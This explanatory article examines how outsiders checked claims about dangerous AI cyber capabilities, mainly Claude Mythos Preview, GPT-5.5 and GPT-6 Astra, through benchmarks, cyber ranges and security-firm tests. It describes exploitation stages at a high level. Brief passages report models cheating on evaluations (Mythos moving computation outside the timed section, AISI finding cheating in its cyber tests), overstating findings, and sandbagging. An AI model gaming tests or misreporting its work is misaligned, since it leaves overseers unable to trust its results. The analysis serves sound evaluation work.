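# Independent replication of headline claims about dangerous AI capabilities

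## What is claimed, and what counts as checking it

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause severe harm if people misused it or left it unchecked. Most public concern is about cyber attack, biology, and autonomy (the ability to copy itself or to work for long periods without direction). AI companies, security firms, academics and governments regularly announce that a model has or lacks such a capability. Independent replication is any attempt by people who neither built the model nor made the announcement to see whether they get the same result, with the original test or a different one.

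The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 illustrates how much there can be to check. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, said it would not put the model on general release. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker could use, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company warned that the consequences could be severe once such skills spread. It gave access to a group of partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's abilities, risks and tests published the same day, attributes the decision to restrict access largely to the model's cyber skills. Anthropic adds in a footnote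 that its own safety policy had not required the restriction.

### Five claims in one headline

The simplest claim is that the model did what Anthropic reported. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's technical account. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 17-year-old flaw in a related system, FreeBSD, that gave an attacker complete control of a server. Outsiders can inspect both. But maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws when the post appeared, so Anthropic kept the rest secret, and the researchers conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from files, so that anyone could later confirm that Anthropic had those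 files in April, but a hash alone doesn't show what a file contains. The figure of "thousands" is also partly an extrapolation. Hired experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, but Anthropic sent reviewers the most severe reports rather than a random sample.

Another claim concerns the size of the advance. Carlini and colleagues tested whether models could write exploits, working methods of attack, for flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. According to a footnote, the test target lacked the browser's process sandbox, a barrier that would confine such an attack in real use. In the formal version of the test, with 250 trials, Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview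 stayed well ahead when testers removed those two, so the advance on this test is large, but the figure of 181 counts successful runs rather than different ways into a browser.

"Advance" also covers two skills, finding flaws and exploiting them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) treats them separately. Epoch AI merged about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one scale, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval, three to thirteen months). On finding flaws, Epoch AI could not say how much of the apparent jump came from the model and how much from the money that Anthropic and its partners had suddenly begun to spend on the search.

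Carlini and colleagues use "fully autonomously" to mean that no person took part after the initial request, and the FreeBSD attack fits that definition. An independent security firm had already got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with human guidance, so the guidance is the only difference between the two models in this case. People had still built the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and splits up its work. This scaffold had Mythos Preview rank every file in a program by how likely it was to contain a flaw, set a separate copy to work on each promising file, and had a final copy check the reports. People were more directly involved in one of the most alarming exploits, a web page that let an attacker write to the core of a visitor's operating system. The model found and assembled the first stage alone, and researchers then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity".

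How much withholding one model helps depends on whether other models have the same capabilities. The April post mostly compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's own earlier models, so it doesn't show how rivals' models, or freely downloadable ones, would have done with the same scaffold. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long.

The warning about harm is a forecast, and test scores can't show whether it is right. The harm depends on who gets access and how quickly defenders patch. Carlini and colleagues themselves expect defenders to benefit more than attackers eventually, after a difficult transition. As Epoch AI notes, sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. That is a fair point about harm, but it has no bearing on whether the feats took place.

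### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risk. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a framework should ideally take an "if-then" form: if a model crosses a set level on a measurable indicator of risk, safeguards of a set strength must be in place. Tests are supposed to show whether a model has crossed that level. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that, in practice, many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition.

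Anthropic evaluated Mythos Preview with automated tests, sessions in which experts probed the model for dangerous help, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Outside groups also tested it. A system card reports the results, often beside the score the developer would consider notable, and then gives the developer's judgement of the risk. That judgement has become harder to base on numbers. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks (contained hacking exercises where the goal is to retrieve a hidden string), Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, on each of ten tries. Once a model solves every challenge in a test, the test can no longer measure the limit of its ability, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was relying more and more on subjective judgement.

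Scores also depend on which version of the model the testers had. Developers save versions, or checkpoints, as training proceeds. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and reported the highest score. It used a single earlier checkpoint for the slower trials with people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it got stronger cyber results from a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview than from the first one it received, although both had the same name.

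The scaffold can matter as much as the model. On one task, speeding up a piece of low-level code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold one with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equal to eight hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold one as equal to forty, so changing the scaffold moved the same model from below the eight-hour threshold to well above the forty-hour one. Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, achieved a 399-fold speed-up.

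Computing budget has a similar but uneven effect. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, than testers usually allow. Raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on average on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, but almost nothing on a medical benchmark and a software benchmark. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models tended to score higher at large budgets, where they could solve harder tasks, so a fixed budget understates each new generation more than the last. AISI still caps one of its test suites at 2.5 million tokens to keep scores comparable over time, and states that this understates what the models can do.

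Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, training and computing power. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that without a description of it, a claim about a model "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". Weak elicitation lowers scores, but errors can also raise them. On Anthropic's research tasks, Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat, and Anthropic had to exclude the affected runs. One way was to move the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed.

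### Capability, willingness and risk

A model may be able to do something and still refuse. The test framework *FUSE* (2026) therefore pairs two numbers: how often a model refuses harmful requests, and how harmful its answers are when it complies. Suppose that two models give equally harmful answers when they comply, but one refuses 99 requests in 100 and the other refuses one. A reader who sees only the severity of the answers can't tell them apart, although the second hands out 99 times as much harmful help. The reverse mistake threatens outsiders who test the public version of a model, collect refusals, and record an inability. Developers use helpful-only versions to avoid it. (Sandbagging, deliberate underperformance on a test, can produce the same false impression.)

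Assessing risk takes more than confirming a capability. Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument developers can make that a system is safe: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A successful replication of a capability refutes only the first argument. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that best kept to intended behaviour, but also as probably its greatest alignment risk, because people give more capable systems harder work, wider powers and less supervision.

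The same capability carries different risks depending on who has access to it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that general release would need safeguards against misuse that neither the company nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built yet. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, with extra layers of protection, to the public.

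### The kinds of check

In the most direct check, outsiders run the same test on the same model. If they get the same score, the developer did not invent or miscalculate it, but a badly designed test will mislead them too. Such checks are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a study of published test results, found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of nearly 50,000 model-benchmark pairs. Of the individual results, 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed for a rerun. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of Mythos Preview, which outsiders have evaluated, although redactions and in-house methods still prevent anyone from rerunning the tests behind the safety claims.

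Outsiders can also run a new test of their own on the same model. This can show that a skill extends beyond the tasks the developer chose, but not whether the developer's number was right, since the new test may be harder or easier.

People without access to the model often try the same task with other models. Success shows that other models have the skill, but it isn't evidence for or against the maker's claim about what the original model did. The comparison also depends heavily on the details of the task. Anthropic's scaffold worked through whole programs file by file, so a replicator who gives another model the faulty lines is setting it an easier problem.

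Field records, such as maintainers' patch logs and reports of attacks, can show that flaws were real and whether harm followed. They rarely show how much of this the model caused, because new funding and attention tend to arrive at the same time.

Trials with people measure uplift directly, but they are small and have to use a safe stand-in for the dangerous task. In one of Anthropic's trials, twelve biologists with Mythos Preview and six with only the internet wrote protocols for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The Mythos group did significantly better, averaging 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18. None of the participants produced a complete protocol, and the trial didn't require them to carry one out in a laboratory.

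Some claims concern what happens inside a company, such as whether AI already speeds up its research, and only someone who reviews the company's records can check them. Readers then have to trust the reviewer. Anthropic attributed a jump in its models' abilities to advances by human researchers. It called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", and it gave outside reviewers more detail.

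A check can end in one of five verdicts. Each verdict applies to a single claim about a particular version of a model, so one headline may have several.

- Confirmed: outsiders find the result at about the stated size, under the conditions that the claim implies.
- Confirmed in a narrower form: the result is real, but smaller than announced, or it holds only under conditions that the headline left out. Anthropic's staff met this internally. In the first weeks of use, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. On inspection the contributions were real but smaller or different in kind, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified.
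- Found to be understated: outsiders get more out of the model than the announcement claimed, or find an ability that the developer thought absent.
- Not confirmed: a serious attempt, with suitable access and effort, fails to find the result. The claim may still be true.
- Impossible to check: outsiders lack the model, the test or the evidence. This verdict can lapse, as it will for Anthropic's hashed files once the company publishes them.

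### Why a failed replication may prove little

Success is stronger evidence about a model's capabilities than failure. A model that completes a task without cheating or recalling a published answer can do it, while a failure shows only that the model didn't complete the task in one set-up and within one budget.

The OpenBSD search shows how easily a replicator could miss a real flaw. Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold a thousand times for under $20,000, and the run that found the flaw cost under $50. If, for illustration, every run had a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding it, fifty runs would miss it about 95% of the time (0.999^50 ≈ 0.95), so a brief attempt that found nothing would be very weak evidence against the claim. To have a 95% chance of success, a replicator would need about 3,000 runs, which would cost up to $60,000.

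Some observers concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to the use of different checkpoints. Some comparisons used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger one. Other comparisons used tests so near saturation that they could not have distinguished the two models.

Small shortfalls in elicitation can also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if a study gets 90% of the available performance on each of nine settings, and the losses are independent, it captures only 39% of the total. They acknowledge that independence is a simplification, because one setting can make up for another. Their audit of 18,574 academic papers suggests that the problem is common. The median paper tested models well behind the best then available, and about half of the abstracts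 drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The size of the lag is less certain than its direction, because few papers state when they ran their tests, and the median gap among those that do was about a third as large. A lag also doesn't make a finding wrong, and they did not rerun any of the studies with better models.

If a company can answer every failed replication by saying that the critics didn't try hard enough, its claim becomes untestable. Replicators can reduce this risk by first showing that their set-up reproduces a known success, and by reporting results across a range of budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. If the success rate levelled off long before the tokens ran out, a bigger budget alone probably would not have changed the result. Developers can help by stating the checkpoint, scaffold, budget and number of attempts behind their claim. Critics then know what a fair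 attempt requires, and the developer has a much weaker excuse if such an attempt fails.

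## Outside tests of the same model

### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI tested Mythos Preview on its own tasks rather than Anthropic's. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged the results of five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. It rates a task as expert-level if it typically requires ten or more years of security experience. AISI has few such tasks, and the 70-task subset used for the comparisons in its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* includes only eight.

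A real attack combines many skills that capture-the-flag tasks test one at a time. AISI imitates such attacks with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must complete a series of steps. "The Last Ones" is a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside it and needs 32 steps to take full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

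Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. The model was still making progress at that limit, so a larger budget would probably raise the success rate above 3 in 10. But both ranges are easier than a real target, because they have no active defenders or defensive software and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would get through good defences. The results support Anthropic's claim of an advance in cyber skill, on tasks that Anthropic did not design. They have little bearing on its claim about unknown flaws in widely used software, because "The Last Ones" contains an attack path that its designers put there.

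In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

### What ten attempts can show

The change from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 doesn't show that the model's ability to take over a network doubled, because ten attempts are too few. For 3 successes in 10, the exact 95% interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 6.7%, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or more successes, and if it were 65.2%, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. Any success rate in the overlap, from about 26% to 65%, could plausibly have produced both results.

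Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the twenty attempts, the chance that exactly three would land in the first group of ten is C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9), or about 15%. Adding the more lopsided splits gives 18.5%, and counting the same splits in the opposite direction doubles that. So if the two checkpoints were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they call a difference real.

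The test was too small to show whether the checkpoints differed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed roughly 42 attempts with each version. AISI puts the cost of a full-length run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 42 attempts would have cost about $3,600 with that model and several times as much with a more expensive one. That seems a modest price for a result that governments may act on.

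The better reason to think the newer checkpoint was stronger is that more than one result supports this. It also completed "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version never had. If AISI gave the earlier version ten attempts at that range too, the change from no completions to three is weak evidence by itself (p ≈ 0.21), but it adds some support to the other result. The intervals also reflect only chance variation between repeated attempts at one network. More attempts would not reduce the doubt about whether that network resembles a real company's.

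### Why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked equal

GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the Mythos Preview checkpoint that AISI tested in April. Because GPT-5.5 was on general release, this match made Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview look weak. But according to Epoch AI, Project Glasswing's partners had the stronger version that AISI tested later.

Other comparisons relied on saturated tests, on which both models scored close to the maximum. AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks included six that would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the cap and the sixth every time without it. A far more capable model could not have scored much higher. A test can also be saturated below 100% if some of its tasks are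 faulty. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, had descriptions too vague for a fair test, so it treated 95% as a perfect score.

Epoch AI built its combined scale of cyber benchmarks to get round both problems. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so the scale can include models that took only some of the tests. Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the leading scores since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of the line each new model came. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (90% interval, one to five months). The two models' intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain, though Epoch AI says Mythos Preview is much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

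An outsider did the calculation, but many of the scores it used did not come from outsiders. Several came from OpenAI's system cards. The scoring rules also varied, with some benchmarks crediting a single attempt and others the best of eight or more. According to Epoch AI, much of Mythos Preview's lead came from AISI's ranges, the academic benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's own set of attacks on financial programs. Outsiders ran the model themselves only on AISI's ranges, and Anthropic's staff ran it on the other three.

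### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested exploitation and was still hard enough to separate the leading models. It used 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. For each flaw, a model received a short description, the code change that fixed it, and 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use. V8's sandbox, which stops a corrupted web page from reaching memory outside its own area, stayed on.

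Most earlier tests counted a crash as success. Lee and Brumley divided the path from a crash to full control into 16 abilities on five levels, and a program tests for each one. To confirm that an exploit can read forbidden memory, for instance, the program hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. It repeats the check three times with different memory layouts, so a model can't pass by printing the expected answer or reusing an address it saw once. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model exploited to each stage in at least one of three runs.

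| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 23 |
| Controls memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Reaches memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirects the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row means little, because the models were given the fix and could see from it where the fault was. The gap first appears at the sandbox. A difference of 18 of 41 against 0 of 41 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test that gave 37% for AISI's two checkpoints gives less than one in a million here. GPT-5.5 achieved a full exploit on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool, so a better scaffold closed very little of the gap. Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 a run, against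 $51 for GPT-5.5 in the same set-up.

One case counts against the possibility that the model was remembering published exploits for these flaws, which were all public. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, quote Lee on an exploit by the model that was far more reliable than the published ones. Lee had privately discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. There was no public information on the technique for the model to copy. This is a single example, chosen because it was impressive, but Lee is a specialist who knew what had been published.

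Brumley told Infosecurity Magazine that ExploitBench was the first independent benchmark of its kind. Its design and grading are independent, but the Mythos Preview runs are less so. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that the company ran all the Claude models and gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. Lee and Brumley published the transcripts for the public models only. This arrangement makes an invented score very unlikely, but other researchers can't yet examine the evidence themselves.

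A second academic benchmark found a much smaller gap. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) assembled 898 flaws from ordinary applications, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each model started from an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to turn it into a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15. On the Linux flaws, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview 22 to 12. The team's academics designed the benchmark, but the team also included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic again ran Mythos Preview.

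Several differences in the set-up could explain why Mythos Preview's lead shrank. The usual defences were on in ExploitBench but off for the main ExploitGym results, and Mythos Preview stood out at getting past the sandbox. Each model also used its developer's preferred scaffold. The time limit probably mattered too. Mythos Preview used 102 of its 120 minutes on an average task and GPT-5.5 only 70, so the limit probably cut off more of Mythos Preview's attempts. Lee and Brumley object to wall-clock limits because such limits penalise a model whose provider responds slowly. The claim that Mythos Preview is "well ahead of GPT-5.5" therefore applies to hardened targets and holds only in a narrower form elsewhere.

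ExploitGym also shows how much a score can depend on what testers accept as success. Mythos Preview captured the hidden string in 226 tasks, but Wang and colleagues counted only the 157 in which a second AI system judged that Mythos Preview had used the intended flaw. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A raw success count from any of these tests may therefore be too high unless someone has read the transcripts.

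### Two security companies' tests

XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing (authorised attacks on a customer's systems to find weaknesses), tested Mythos Preview at Anthropic's invitation. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) calls the model a major advance. XBOW set up versions of open-source web applications that had known flaws, and gave each model 80 actions to find a flaw and prove that it could be exploited. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the site's source code.

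Those percentages are relative. A 42% cut could take the share of missed flaws from 50% to 29%, or from 10% to about 6%. XBOW also found weaknesses that Anthropic's announcement had not emphasized. The model tended to overstate how much its findings mattered. It correctly judged whether a script was safe to run against a customer's site 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6, and it often erred by applying a rule too literally and missing its purpose. Ziegler found that, after adjusting for running costs, Mythos Preview was not the best choice on XBOW's benchmarks, and that it often made more sense to let a cheaper model work for longer.

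XBOW stands to gain from one of its conclusions, that a strong model still needs a product like XBOW's around it. Its findings about the model's cost and poor safety judgement are more credible, because they don't flatter Anthropic and XBOW had less to gain from reporting them.

In August, Semgrep, which sells tools that scan code for flaws, published a much less flattering result in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026). The test covered one class of web flaw, the insecure direct object reference, in which a site doesn't check permissions, so a user can see someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. Mythos found 20 of the 144 such flaws that human reviewers had confirmed in four codebases, a recall (the share of real flaws found) of 13.9%. Its precision (the share of its reports that were correct) was 80%. Among 17 configurations,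 it ranked fifth on precision and fifteenth on recall. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2% of the flaws, and GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, beat Mythos on both measures for $2.84 a run.

Semgrep gives several reasons to treat the ranking with caution. It could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's Claude Security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, while this benchmark counts only one. Semgrep used a language model to judge whether Mythos's reports matched the known flaws, but used fixed rules for the other models, and it was rerunning its tests because the choice of rule had changed the results. The results also depended heavily on the scaffold. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best scaffold as in its worst. Semgrep also sells a competing product, and it names the model only as "Mythos", so it is unclear whether it tested Mythos Preview or the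 later Mythos 5.

Some of the gaps are also tiny. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, had a recall of 16.0% against 13.9% for Mythos, a difference of about three of the 144 flaws in the test. The 95% interval for Mythos runs from about 9% to 21%, so this result doesn't show which model has the higher recall. The gap between Mythos and Opus 5, about 35 flaws, is too large to be due to chance, though the scaffold or the scoring may account for much of it.

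Semgrep's result doesn't contradict ExploitBench, because spotting a missing permission check requires understanding who should see what, which has little in common with corrupting a browser's memory. But the result is evidence against any general claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and it fits Epoch AI's doubt about how much Mythos Preview had improved at finding them. Smaller models also recognised some of the bugs Anthropic showcased, which supports the same conclusion.

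### The joint test of Kimi K3

Outside testers can also check whether a new model has caught up. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make its parameters downloadable by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together between those dates. The timing mattered because once a model's parameters are public, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

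CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models. On ExploitBench it achieved no full exploits in 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. On the cyber range "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable models, but it completed the range once in ten attempts. That one success shows the model can complete the range, but its reliability is almost unknown, because the confidence interval for its success rate extends from under 1% to about 45%. Three months earlier, only Mythos Preview had completed the range. By July four closed models had also done so, and the best two succeeded in 6 and 7 attempts out of 10.

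The government testers called their assessment preliminary. How they had to host the model limited them to a selection of tests, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 came from ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure full ability. They left Kimi K3's on, but those safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. AISI had already estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber skill by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It thought its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it had made no special effort to elicit their full ability.

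Testers from two governments found that the leading models of July produced full exploits for about half the vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, close to the 18 that Lee and Brumley had reported for Mythos Preview in May. Newer models had appeared by July, so this wasn't a rerun of the May result, but it makes it harder to believe that Anthropic's role in the earlier runs had inflated the score by much.

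### GPT-6 Astra and the tests of autumn 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, four months after the benchmark's publication. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had said that the company could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety framework. Other public cyber benchmarks have also quickly become too easy. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites the co-founder of the security firm Armadin, whose AI agents beat all of them within four weeks.

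OpenAI doubted GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. The software flaws in that test had been public for some time, so the model's training data might have included solutions to them, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an Italian IT firm's review of the announcement, gives the results from OpenAI's tables. Astra scored 100% on the original set and 39.0% on the new one, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 11.5%.

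Some of that drop may be due to memorization and some to harder flaws, and the scores alone can't separate the two. Either way, the original set understated Astra's relative lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored about 1.3 times as high as Sol on that set and 3.4 times as high on the new one. Testing on new flaws is the obvious way to rule out memorization, but OpenAI's new set is internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the more informative result.

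A developer and an outsider can publish very different figures without either being wrong, as a dispute over another of Astra's scores shows. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out as it plays, so it tests general reasoning rather than a dangerous skill. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000, with a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued in July that the standard set-up understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

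ARC Prize confirmed OpenAI's 99.9% score for Astra under OpenAI's conditions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including The Next Web's own, then mistakenly compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% on that scaffold, still a very large advance.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a score for its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that Epoch AI had developed. When Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 the following spring, the score was much lower. This showed that customers were getting less than the announcement had led them to expect, but not that the first score was false, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model.

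The fullest outside evidence on Astra's cyber skills comes from Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several developers and worked with OpenAI on this evaluation. In its FrontierCyber suite, the model gets a goal and current software or hardware with no planted flaws, and has to find its own way in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra found several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker), including one that let it run commands on servers using a popular database. On a separate suite of multi-stage attacks, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. The two models were about the same at evading detection (52% for Astra and 51% for Sol).

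Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the "hard" challenges (17%) than on the "easy" ones (14%), and Astra did better on "hard" than on "medium". The total of 86 against 34 is therefore more informative than the results by level. No model solved any challenge at the top level, "elite".

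According to noze, OpenAI's expert-led assessments found that Astra without its safeguards could use previously unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers. In Irregular's tests, Astra also broke a browser's JavaScript engine, but with the browser's content sandbox switched off. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Outsiders have confirmed a large advance over the previous model, but the claim that matters most for the "critical" rating, that Astra can break into hardened targets, still rests on OpenAI's own assessments. Irregular's failure to reproduce that result is weak evidence against the claim unless the two teams gave the model comparable targets, time and expert help.

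## Attempts to repeat showcased feats with other models

Few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, but anyone could study the handful of flaws that Anthropic had described and maintainers had fixed. That month three companies that sell security tools, AISLE, Vidoc Security and Semgrep, gave the affected code to other models to see whether they would find the same flaws. AISLE and Vidoc concluded that the capability was already widespread, while Semgrep concluded that other models failed without very revealing hints. The companies disagreed mostly because they gave the models very different amounts of help.

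### Three tests of the same flaws

AISLE set the easiest task. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company gave eight models only the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw and an explanation of its context, including that part of the input came from the network. The flaw is a common kind, in which a program copies incoming data into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits. All eight found it in one request each, without tools. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

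The OpenBSD flaw was much harder because a model has to work out how several conditions interact when numbers become too large for the program to compare correctly. Only one of the eight models, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, recovered the full chain of reasoning. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw well, classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

Vidoc gave its models more of the work. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in opencode, an open-source coding agent. Vidoc chose the file, and the model then divided it into pieces. A separate copy of the model examined each piece and could consult other files. The FreeBSD file became 42 pieces, and the line numbers in the prompts came from the model's own plan. (The published prompt for Botan, a cryptography library, also names a second file to consult,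 and Vidoc does not explain who chose it.)

Each model had three runs per flaw, at less than $30 per file. Both reproduced the FreeBSD and Botan flaws every time, but only Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD one. On FFmpeg, a video library, both models searched the right general area but didn't find the flaw. They also got only partway on wolfSSL, a cryptography library. The closest run found a missing check in the right place but misidentified the security rule the code broke, so it got the consequences wrong.

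Of these attempts, Semgrep's gave the models the least help. *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes giving five models a whole file and a short request to find the vulnerability, with eight runs per model for each flaw. Over 80 runs on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD files, a model named the right function as its main finding only three times, and no run described either flaw completely. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven of its eight FreeBSD runs, but only after reporting a different flaw.

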